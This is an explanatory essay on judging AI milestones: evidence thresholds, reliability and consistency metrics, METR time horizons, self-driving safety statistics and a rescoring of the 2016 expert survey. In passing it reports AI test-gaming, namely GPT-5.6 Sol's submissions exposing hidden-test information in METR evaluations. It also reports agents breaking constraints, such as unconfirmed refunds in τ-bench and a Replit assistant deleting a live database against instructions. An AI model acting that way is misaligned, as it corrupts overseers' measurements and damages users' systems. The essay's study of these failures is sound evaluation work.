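# Laboratory demonstration or reliable deployment: deciding when an AI milestone has been reached

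## What it means to say an AI milestone has been reached

Several different states of the world could make the sentence "AI can drive a car" true. On a loose reading, it is true once a car has driven itself along a prepared route in a filmed demonstration. On a strict reading, it is true only when a car will reliably take a member of the public across an unfamiliar city, at night and in the rain, with nobody ready to take the wheel. The second can come years after the first, and in the meantime two people who agree on every fact about the cars can disagree about whether AI can drive.

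An AI milestone is the point at which AI first becomes able to do a stated task, such as driving a car, translating a novel or writing working software. To date a milestone, people need a threshold, meaning the kind and amount of evidence they require before they consider it reached. The statement "AI can drive a car" describes a milestone without specifying a threshold.

Arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, have the same omission. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, considered the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against competing families of definition. The claim met only the definitions based on task performance. It failed those based on a psychometric profile or the efficiency of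 learning new skills, and it could not be judged under an economic definition without evidence that the systems were replacing labour. A single author chose the definitions and did the scoring, so the exercise illustrates the problem more than it measures it. The same problem arises in driving, where a phrase like "better than the average human" does not specify which humans, which tasks or which conditions.

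### Five thresholds

Five thresholds cover the usual ways of settling such claims.

- A *selected demonstration* is a success that the developer shows, without necessarily disclosing the failed attempts or the preparation behind it.
- A *benchmark result* is a score on a fixed set of test tasks, marked by a fixed rule.
- *Supervised use* is real work that the system does while a person checks or can correct each result.
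- *Limited unsupervised service* is real work that the system does without a person checking each result, within stated places, conditions or task types.
- *General reliable use* is dependable unsupervised work across the conditions in which people do the same task.

The examples below are invented, and each shows the sort of event that would meet the threshold.

| Threshold | Driving | Translation | Coding |
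|---|---|---|---|
| Selected demonstration | A company films one car completing one route | A company publishes a page that its system translated well | A presenter has a system build a small game on stage |
| Benchmark result | A car earns a passing mark on a fixed test course | A system earns a high score on a fixed set of news sentences | A system solves most of a fixed set of programming problems |
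| Supervised use | A car steers through traffic while its driver watches the road | A translator corrects a machine draft before delivering it | A programmer reads each proposed change before accepting it |
| Limited unsupervised service | Driverless taxis carry passengers within one district | A shop posts machine-translated product listings unread | A system updates one kind of file without a review of each change |
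| General reliable use | Cars drive themselves wherever and whenever people drive | A system handles contracts, novels and medical leaflets with no reviser | A system does the ordinary work of software teams with nobody checking each change |

Researchers disagree about which threshold an AI system must meet before we say it "can" do a task. In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper that sorts AI systems into levels on the way to AGI, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) argue for "potential, not deployment", meaning it should be enough that a system demonstrably performs the required tasks at the required level. They argue that deployment also depends on law, social acceptance, ethics and safety, so a definition that requires it partly measures things other than the technology. A 2016 survey of AI researchers took a similar approach, defining a task as "feasible" if a best-resourced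 laboratory could implement it in less than a year if it chose to.

This is a good argument against waiting for mass adoption, but it doesn't justify trusting a promotional video. Morris and colleagues require a system to perform a whole set of tasks at a stated level, and a single selected success doesn't show that. They also concede that a system may perform at a lower level in deployment than on a benchmark. For example, they rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" (at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults), but say it may be only "Competent" (at or above the 50th percentile) in practice, because most users cannot write the prompts that bring out its best work. The choice between judging potential and judging deployment can therefore change whether a milestone counts as reached, even when nobody disputes what the system can produce for an expert user.

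### What a bare "can" leaves open

Even with a threshold in place, the word "can" does not specify the success rate, the range of conditions, the amount of human help or the cost.

Reliability is how often a system succeeds over repeated attempts under the conditions of use. Suppose a system succeeds on 90% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. A developer who needs one good video has a 99.999% chance of getting it within five attempts. A customer who needs the job done every weekday has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of getting through a week without a failure.

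An average success rate also hides how the failures fall. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as browsing or editing records. They run every task several times, note the share $p$ of runs that succeed, and give the task a consistency score of

$$(2p - 1)^2$$

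A task scores 1 when its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 when they split evenly. An agent's consistency is its average score across tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed half the time overall. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks has a consistency of 1, while one with an even chance on every task has a consistency close to 0 over many runs. A user can work around the first agent's failures by giving it only the tasks it solves, but can't do this with the second. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task on two benchmarks, one of general assistance and one of simulated customer service, and found low consistency across the models, even recent ones with much better accuracy. Two benchmarks are a narrow sample, and they tried only one software set-up on each, but the result is enough to show that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee high consistency.

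The required success rate depends on how serious a failure would be. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, but a tool that drafts emails wouldn't need to be that reliable.

The range of conditions matters just as much. For a car, it includes roads, weather, light and the behaviour of other drivers. For a software agent, it can include differences as slight as the wording of a request. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". When they reworded instructions without changing the meaning, many models did worse, although most coped well with injected technical faults. A claim that a system "can" handle cancellations may therefore be true for the phrasing tested but not for some of the phrasings customers use.

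Human help is easy to overlook because it can come before, during or after the task. Engineers may map the route in advance, a driver may take over at a difficult junction, or an editor may pick the best of ten drafts. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades agents by the role left to the user, somewhat as car engineers grade driving automation, and treats autonomy as a design decision that need not closely match capability. The paper's running example keeps the model, tools and working environment constant and varies only how much the user has to do. A supervisor's presence therefore partly reflects how the product was designed, and does not prove that the system needs one.

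Cost decides whether anyone would use the system for the job. A driverless taxi that needs a large staff behind the scenes can drive, in one sense, but it will not replace many drivers. Some definitions include cost. Aguilera Briones notes that expert surveys have defined high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The word "unaided" also rules out human help. Rabanser and colleagues found that the computation an agent used could vary widely between runs of the same task, so an average price may still mislead.

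A developer can improve one of these quantities by giving up some of another. A self-driving car succeeds more often if it is restricted to dry roads, has a safety driver or uses more expensive sensors, so its success rate means little unless the other three quantities are also known.

### Why the thresholds are not a ladder

AI systems don't have to reach the five thresholds in order. Supervised use can come before a good score on a demanding test, because the person checking the work makes up for the system's errors. Rabanser and colleagues say that human review allowed AI coding assistants to spread widely despite imperfect reliability. A programmer who can reject a bad suggestion in a few seconds may benefit from a tool that is often wrong. In the researchers' view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable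 working alone.

There are other exceptions to this order. A system may do very well on a benchmark but never enter service, for the legal and social reasons that Morris and colleagues list. A limited unsupervised service may also involve tasks far easier than the benchmark's. For example, a translation system that handles only weather bulletins could work unattended for years and still do badly on a test of legal prose.

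Meeting one threshold sometimes implies meeting another. A system in general reliable use could also run a limited service, since the conditions of the limited service are among those it already handles. But it might not get top marks on every benchmark, because an examiner can always set problems harder than the ordinary work. A milestone therefore has no single place on a scale from "not yet" to "done", and we have to judge separately whether and when a system met each threshold.

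### How a forecasting question settles the matter

In a forecasting question, people give the probability that a stated event will happen, usually by a stated date. Its resolution criteria are the written rules for later declaring it true or false. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the house rules of a large forecasting site, ask question writers to define their terms, name an authoritative source and say in advance how borderline cases will resolve. They also recommend the clairvoyance test, which they credit to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitively whether its criteria had been met. "Will AI be able to drive a car by 2030?" fails because a clairvoyant who had watched every car journey up to that date would still not know what the writer meant by "able".

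A single vague word can make it unclear whether a milestone has been reached. According to FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, the question "Will Waymo expand to London?", about the American driverless-taxi company, has no answer as it stands because "expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these would come months apart. The same problem arises outside AI. *types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet between two people on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a cultured-meat dish for under $100 by the end of 2021. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as regularly selling something, or even as a restaurant, and an arbiter had to settle it.

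GJ Open, another public forecasting site, warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* that a question built around one or two precise scenarios can miss other ways the important event might happen. The site therefore words some questions more loosely and reserves the final decision for itself, consulting outside experts or voiding the question if necessary. For an AI milestone, this means that whoever resolves a loosely worded question partly chooses the threshold.

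Once the outcome is known, a Brier score measures how close the probabilities came. For $N$ yes-or-no questions it is

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(f_t - o_t)^2$$

where $f_t$ is the probability given to event $t$, and $o_t$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better: 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A person who always says 50% scores 0.25, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* points out. GJ Open adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which exactly doubles the result for a question of this kind, so its scores run from 0 to 2.

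The meteorologist Glenn Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by shading their answers. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the measure for weather forecasts, and a line of algebra shows why it works. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability $p$ but reports $f$, the score to expect is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

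Only the term $(f-p)^2$ depends on the report, and it is smallest when $f = p$. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting the probability they actually believe, provided that they and the person resolving the question have the same event in mind.

Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to "AI will drive a car by 2030" and 20% to "AI will translate a novel by 2030". A company then films one successful drive, but no car is close to general reliable use, and no system translates a novel by any standard. If the driving question accepts a selected demonstration, the squared errors are (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, and the Brier score is their average, 0.065. If it requires general reliable use, the driving error becomes (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 and the Brier score rises to 0.265, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to both questions. The threshold is part of what the forecaster is predicting,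 so changing it afterwards means scoring a prediction that nobody made, which is why Metaculus strongly discourages edits once a question has opened.

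## What one success, a test score and a service record each prove

Elementary probability shows how much a filmed success, a test score or a service record can establish about a system. Most of the arithmetic uses the rule that $k$ independent attempts, each with probability $p$ of success, all succeed with probability $p^k$.

### One filmed success

A developer who wants a video needs only one success. Each attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so $k$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and the chance of at least one success is

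$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a robot folds a shirt correctly on 10% of its attempts. Over 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Someone who sees only a successful attempt can't tell this robot from one that works nearly every time.

The video is weak evidence of reliability if the developer could choose which attempt to show. Suppose a viewer starts out thinking it equally likely that the robot succeeds 10% of the time or 90% of the time. If the developer can make 20 attempts and needs only one success to show, the worse robot yields a video 88% of the time and the better one practically always does. Seeing the video therefore raises the probability of the better robot only from 50% to 53%. If the developer instead announces a single attempt in advance and broadcasts it live, a success raises the probability to 90%. The footage could be identical in both cases, but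 in the live broadcast the developer had no chance to leave out failures.

A selected demonstration proves that success is possible under the conditions shown, with whatever preparation went into it. For some milestones that is enough. If the milestone is proving a particular theorem, one correct proof settles it, however many failed attempts came before. But a shirt-folding robot has to succeed repeatedly, which a single demonstration can't establish.

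### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers who test AI systems call the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds pass@k. It suits work such as programming, where automatic tests can pick out a correct answer from several wrong ones. A customer-service agent usually gets one chance with each customer, so Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed, averaged across tasks. For a single task with $p = 0.6$ and $k = 8$,

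$$\text{pass@}8 = 1 - 0.4^8 \approx 99.9\%, \qquad \text{pass}^\wedge 8 = 0.6^8 \approx 1.7\%$$

Both figures describe the same agent on the same task.

To estimate these quantities, researchers run a task $n$ times, count the $c$ successes and consider every possible group of $k$ runs:

$$\text{pass}^\wedge k = \binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

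If an agent succeeds in four of five runs of a task, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.6. No pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 1. The benchmark's score is the average over all its tasks.

τ-bench (tau-bench) simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent under test has a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database. At the end of the conversation, a program compares the database with the one correct result and checks that the agent gave the customer the required information. GPT-4o, the best model that Yao and colleagues tested, completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks on average. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%.

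That is a steep drop, but much less steep than $p^k$ would give. If GPT-4o had a 61% chance on every shop task, its pass^8 would be 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The actual figure is higher because tasks differ in difficulty. For example, an agent that always solves a quarter of the tasks and has a 48% chance on each of the others would average 61% and have a pass^8 of about 25%. Evaluators therefore can't calculate pass^k from an average score alone and have to repeat the runs to measure it.

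A benchmark result also depends on the marking. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can get full marks after breaking the rules, for instance by issuing a refund without asking the customer to confirm. Later work showed that agents can also lose marks for correct work. According to Rabanser and colleagues, a 2025 check found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answers in the marking key, and coding benchmarks have had flawed tests too. On the 26 sound tasks, accuracy rose considerably, but consistency did not reliably improve. *SEATauBench* (2026), an adaptation into South-East Asian languages, uses corrected versions of the shop and airline tasks and reports pass^3 divided by the average success rate. A ratio of 1 means that the agent always solves any task it solves once.

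### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues use twelve metrics that cover consistency, sensitivity to rewording, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how often the agent breaks constraints and how much harm follows). Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They keep safety separate because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1%.

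Overall reliability improved only slightly across the 15 models, which were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, a test of general assistance that involves web browsing and handling files. Recent models state their confidence more accurately, and the newest break fewer constraints. But on GAIA, recent models are no better than earlier ones at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways of approaching a task and so varies more between runs.

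An agent that fails every time gets a perfect consistency score, so these results need careful interpretation. If accuracy rises while consistency stays flat, more tasks may still succeed on every attempt. Pass^k, which counts only repeated success, is more useful for deciding whether a system has met a threshold for unsupervised work. The separate metrics are more useful for finding out why an agent falls short. The researchers also say that their choice of metrics and weights is subjective.

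### How small errors add up over a long task

The rule $p^k$ also applies to the steps within one task. If a task has $n$ steps, each succeeds with probability $r$, and a single failure ruins the result, then the whole task succeeds with probability

$$r^n$$

With 99% reliability per step, a system completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Raising that to 90% would require about 99.9% reliability per step. This is one reason a system can look very good in a short demonstration and still fail at most long jobs.

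The formula assumes that steps are independent and equally reliable, and that mistakes can't be repaired. The last assumption matters a great deal. If the system fixes nine out of ten of its own mistakes, the effective reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the 100-step task succeeds 90% of the time. But an early mistake can also make later ones more likely, which lowers the success rate.

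Experiments support the formula as an approximation. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured success on generated tasks of increasing length in more than 10,000 runs. A geometric decline, the shape of $r^n$, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success dropped sharply, and strong models stayed nearly perfect up to some critical length before failing. A score on tasks just short of that length would not reveal the drop.

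### METR's time horizon

Real tasks don't come with a count of their steps, so METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time skilled humans need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent makes six independent runs at each task. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

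METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In the notation of Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^\beta}$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $S(t)$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

$$t_{80} = h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$$

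A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length, so the agent doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

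The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The values below are METR's, with GPT-5's 80% figure as relayed by tdo (2025) in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform*.

| Model | Task suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Time Horizon 1.1 | At least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | At least 5.2 |

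Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon grew by two minutes. A forecast of a four-hour horizon would have been right at the 50% success rate and far off at 80%. Over longer periods the two horizons have grown at similar rates, according to METR, so this pair of models shouldn't be taken as the trend. Mythos Preview's values come from a newer suite. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on that suite, their horizons shifted somewhat, mostly within the earlier margins of error, so comparisons are safer within a row than between suites.

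If horizons keep doubling at a steady pace, the 80% horizon will reach a given length about 2.5 doublings after the 50% horizon does, because the 50% horizon is 5.5 times as long. That delay is about 17 months at the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for the years since 2019, and about 10 months at the four-month doubling time given in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

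Requiring higher success rates would mean longer delays, but nobody has measured those delays well. Extending GPT-5's fitted curve to a 99% success rate gives a time horizon of about 30 seconds, but the data can't support extrapolating that far. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

#### What the curve can't show

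Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that the curve might reflect the $r^n$ rule. If an agent has the same risk of failing in each minute of human working time, its success rate has a half-life, and the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. In the table, it is only about a fifth for GPT-5 and a tenth for Claude Opus 4.5. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on.

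Zhao shows that the curve can't establish this either. Suppose each task has a constant risk, but some tasks are riskier than others. Almost all the successes on long tasks then come from the less risky kind, so the average success rate falls more slowly than it would with any single half-life. This makes the risk appear to decline during a task, even though it is constant within each one.

Repeated runs help to separate these explanations because they show whether an agent gets different results on the same task. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. In another analysis Zhao cites, requiring four successes out of four made the 50% horizon about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. If every task of a given length were equally hard, the horizon on a curve like GPT-5's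 would shrink much more, by nearly eightfold.

#### Newer models and messier work

METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is only a lower bound. Cheating also makes horizons harder to estimate. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had run in the same set-up. In one case, the model's submissions contained code that exposed information about hidden tests. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs with cheating. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities on just five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

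In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's summary, the new plot includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

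OpenAI's figures for its own research work suggest a similar gap between clean tests and ordinary jobs. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), says that the company's coding agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. Naam argues from similar data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. The comparison isn't exact, because the models and tasks differ and OpenAI's staff may hand over harder work as the agents improve. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead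 of relying on an automatic test. A horizon measured on the benchmark therefore supports a claim about well-specified software tasks, but applying it to a whole job requires further evidence.

### Clean records and rare failures

A benchmark of a few dozen tasks can't reveal a failure that happens once in 10,000 attempts. People need a long service record to detect it, and they then have to work out how much a record without failures proves.

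If each trial fails with probability $f$, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-f)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system completes $n$ trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about $3/n$, because any higher rate would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The approximation works because $\ln(1-f)$ is close to $-f$ when the failure rate $f$ is small. It takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in a thousand. A perfect score on τ-bench's 26 sound airline tasks would be compatible with a failure rate of 11%.

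In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, did this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile is treated as a trial, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. By 2016, Google's test cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

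Even a fleet much safer than human drivers could also fail the test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and one ten times safer would have a 74% chance. If one death occurred, the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

Stronger claims need much more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a fleet was 20% safer, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take about 11 billion. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such models use the Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection matters little for the 11-billion-mile figure, since a fleet would have about 99 deaths over that distance. It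 matters much more for very safe cars. For a fleet 90% safer than human drivers, the same formula gives only about 70 million miles, but the rule of three, which doesn't use the Gaussian distribution, requires 275 million even when nobody dies.

Less severe failures are more common, so they are quicker to measure. By the same method, showing that a fleet matches the human rate would take 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash. Its operator could prove that the fleet crashes less often than human drivers many years before proving that it causes fewer deaths. Inferring a low death rate from a low crash rate is risky, because a system may avoid small collisions and still have rare, serious faults.

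Software agents raise the same problem. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) says that most of their failures are harmless but some are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A record of thousands of successful edits is weak evidence about how likely that kind of failure is, unless the record is long enough to include several chances for it to happen.

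All of these mileage figures depend on assumptions about what counts as a repeat of the same trial:

- *The software stays the same.* After an update, the old miles describe a different system. Developers can argue that a small change preserves most of the evidence, but the formula doesn't tell them how much.
- *The miles are independent.* A single fault in a shared map could affect every car in a fleet on the same morning.
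- *The human rate is known and steady.* It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a fleet could match the old figure and still be more dangerous than the drivers around it.
- *Nobody rescues the car.* In 2016 trained operators almost always sat behind the wheel of test cars, ready to take over, and engineers afterwards worked out what would have happened if they hadn't. A mile that a person saved is not a clean mile.
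- *The roads are representative.* The US figure covers every road, season and hour of the day, and also includes motorcycles and lorries. A driverless taxi service that runs only in a few sunny cities collects evidence about those cities, and 275 million clean miles there would not show how the same cars handle a snowstorm in Minnesota.

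## The 2016 expert survey and the meaning of "feasible"

Forecasters who don't want to wait for a long service record can ask when a laboratory could first build a system that does a task, whether or not anyone deploys it. A team led by AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, took this approach in 2016 when it asked AI researchers about 32 tasks. Some of the dates the researchers gave have since passed, so we can see how much the scoring of their forecasts depends on what counts as success.

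### The respondents and the questions

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In May and June 2016, 352 of them (21%) responded, most of whom worked in universities. Respondents differed little from a sample of non-respondents in seniority, gender or country of origin, but the team couldn't rule out unmeasured differences, such as optimism about AI. Each respondent saw four of the 32 narrow tasks, chosen at random, so between 24 and 52 people gave forecasts for each task.

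AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) counted a task as "feasible" when a laboratory with top-level resources "could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to. It then told respondents: "Ignore the question of whether they would choose to." The survey's better-known instruction, "Think feasibility, not adoption", has the same purpose but comes from a different question, in the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

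The threshold combined the word "feasible" with a standard of performance set in each task description. The poker task required a system to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker. In StarCraft 2, a fast strategy game, a system had to beat the best human players at least half the time, using only a video of the screen. Other tasks required much broader reliability. A system had to assemble any Lego set, prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously", or handle telephone banking as well as human operators and without annoying customers more than they do.

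The team also asked about each task in two ways. Some respondents gave the number of years until the task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave its chance of being feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two versions should lead to the same forecasts, but the median answers gave 28 of the 32 tasks at least an even chance within ten years in the first version and only 16 in the second. For example, respondents to the first version expected an even chance of an AI-composed Top 40 song after ten years, while respondents to the second put its chance within ten years at 27.5%. Grace and colleagues averaged over the two versions and arrived at 20 tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

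### Why feasibility is hard to observe

Feasibility is a lower threshold than deployment. To count as feasible, a telephone-banking system would have to match human operators, but it wouldn't need a buyer or regulatory approval, and it could cost more than the staff it replaced. It wouldn't need to exist yet if a leading laboratory could build it within a year. So we should expect a task to become feasible before any system does it in ordinary use, possibly long before.

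Feasibility is hard to judge because it depends on what a laboratory could have done, and people can observe only what laboratories did. A public demonstration can confirm a forecast of feasibility, since it shows that the task was feasible, probably for up to a year beforehand. If there has been no public demonstration, the forecast could still have been right. The task may have been too hard, but the leading laboratories may also have had no interest in it, or one of them may have succeeded without telling anyone.

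One of the survey's tasks was to beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down towers of blocks with a catapult. The median respondent gave the task a 90% chance of being feasible within six years, the most confident forecast of its kind apart from poker. By early 2023 no AI system was known to have done it, but no major laboratory seemed to have made a serious attempt either. Even someone who could see the whole future wouldn't know whether a serious attempt would have succeeded, so the question of whether the task was feasible fails the clairvoyance test that forecasting sites recommend.

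### How Levermore scored the forecasts

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, compared the forecasts with what AI systems had publicly done by February 2023. He used the version of the survey that asked for the number of years until a given probability, and proceeded as follows:

1. He replaced "feasible" with "publicly achieved", because he had no way of knowing what laboratories could have built or had built in private.
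2. He used the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey. February 2023 was about 6.5 years after it, and the definition allows a laboratory up to a year to implement a feasible task.
3. He rounded each median forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%. If respondents gave a task a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten, he scored it as 10%. He also used 10% for the four tasks whose chances were lower than that.
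4. He judged whether an AI system had met each task description, and calculated the Brier score.

Levermore judged that AI systems had met 10 of the 32 tasks, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. He estimated that the experts had expected about 9. His revised verdicts give the following score:

| Forecast used | Tasks | Judged met | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
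| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Levermore divided 6.80 by 32 to get 0.2125, which he reported as 0.21. He concluded that the experts had done fairly well. Their score would have been worse, between 0.26 and 0.29, if they had expected progress on every task to be 1.5 times slower or 1.5 times faster.

That conclusion is a little generous. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, but answering 30% to everything would have scored 0.215, almost as good as the experts. This comparison isn't fair, because nobody in 2016 knew that about 30% would be the right share, but it does show that the score contains little evidence that the experts could tell which tasks would come first. A test by Levermore supports his conclusion. He shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random and got a much worse score of 0.31, though he did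 this only once.

Levermore estimated nine expected successes by judging roughly where each forecast stood at 5.5 years, but the rounded forecasts in the table add up to only about seven. He acknowledges that rounding down penalises the experts unfairly, but it helped them a good deal on Angry Birds. Their 90% date for that game was six years, just after his cut-off, so he scored the forecast at 50%. If he had used the forecasts for the full 6.5 years, the failure to beat human players would have counted against a 90% forecast, and the overall score would have been 0.23.

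### What one changed verdict does to the score

The score was 0.19 when Levermore first published his analysis on 1 March 2023. Two days later he changed two verdicts in response to readers' comments, which raised the score to 0.21.

Levermore changed the StarCraft milestone from met to not met. AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind system, had beaten professional players, but one reader pointed out that it had not beaten the champions, though it ranked above 99.8% of human players. Levermore decided that "the best human players" should mean the very best. AlphaStar had beaten Serral, a leading professional, only under conditions that heavily restricted him.

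Levermore changed the task of explaining game play from not met to met after three trials with ChatGPT persuaded him. The task was to explain a machine's moves, in any game it plays well, in a way that feels concise and complete to a layman. A reader had played part of a game of chess against ChatGPT, which explained all its moves until it began making impossible ones. Levermore then played Scrabble with it and thought it explained its moves well. He also asked it to imagine watching another AI system play an Atari game for ten seconds, and it gave a clear account of the imaginary moves.

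The number of tasks judged met was 10 both before and after these changes, but the score still got worse. To see why, suppose that a forecast gave a task probability $p$. If the task is judged not met, the squared error is $p^2$. If it is judged met, the squared error is $(1-p)^2$. Changing the verdict from "no" to "yes" therefore changes the average over $N$ tasks by

$$\frac{(1-p)^2 - p^2}{N} = \frac{1-2p}{N}$$

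For a task with a 10% forecast among 32 tasks, changing the verdict from "no" to "yes" raises the score by 0.8 ÷ 32, or 0.025, and changing it from "yes" to "no" lowers the score by the same amount. For a 50% forecast, the score stays the same because the forecaster is equally far from either answer. The StarCraft forecast was 50%, so the new verdict didn't affect the score. The game-explanation forecast was 10%, and its new verdict, based on a few informal trials of a chatbot, accounts for the whole increase in the score from 0.1875 to 0.2125.

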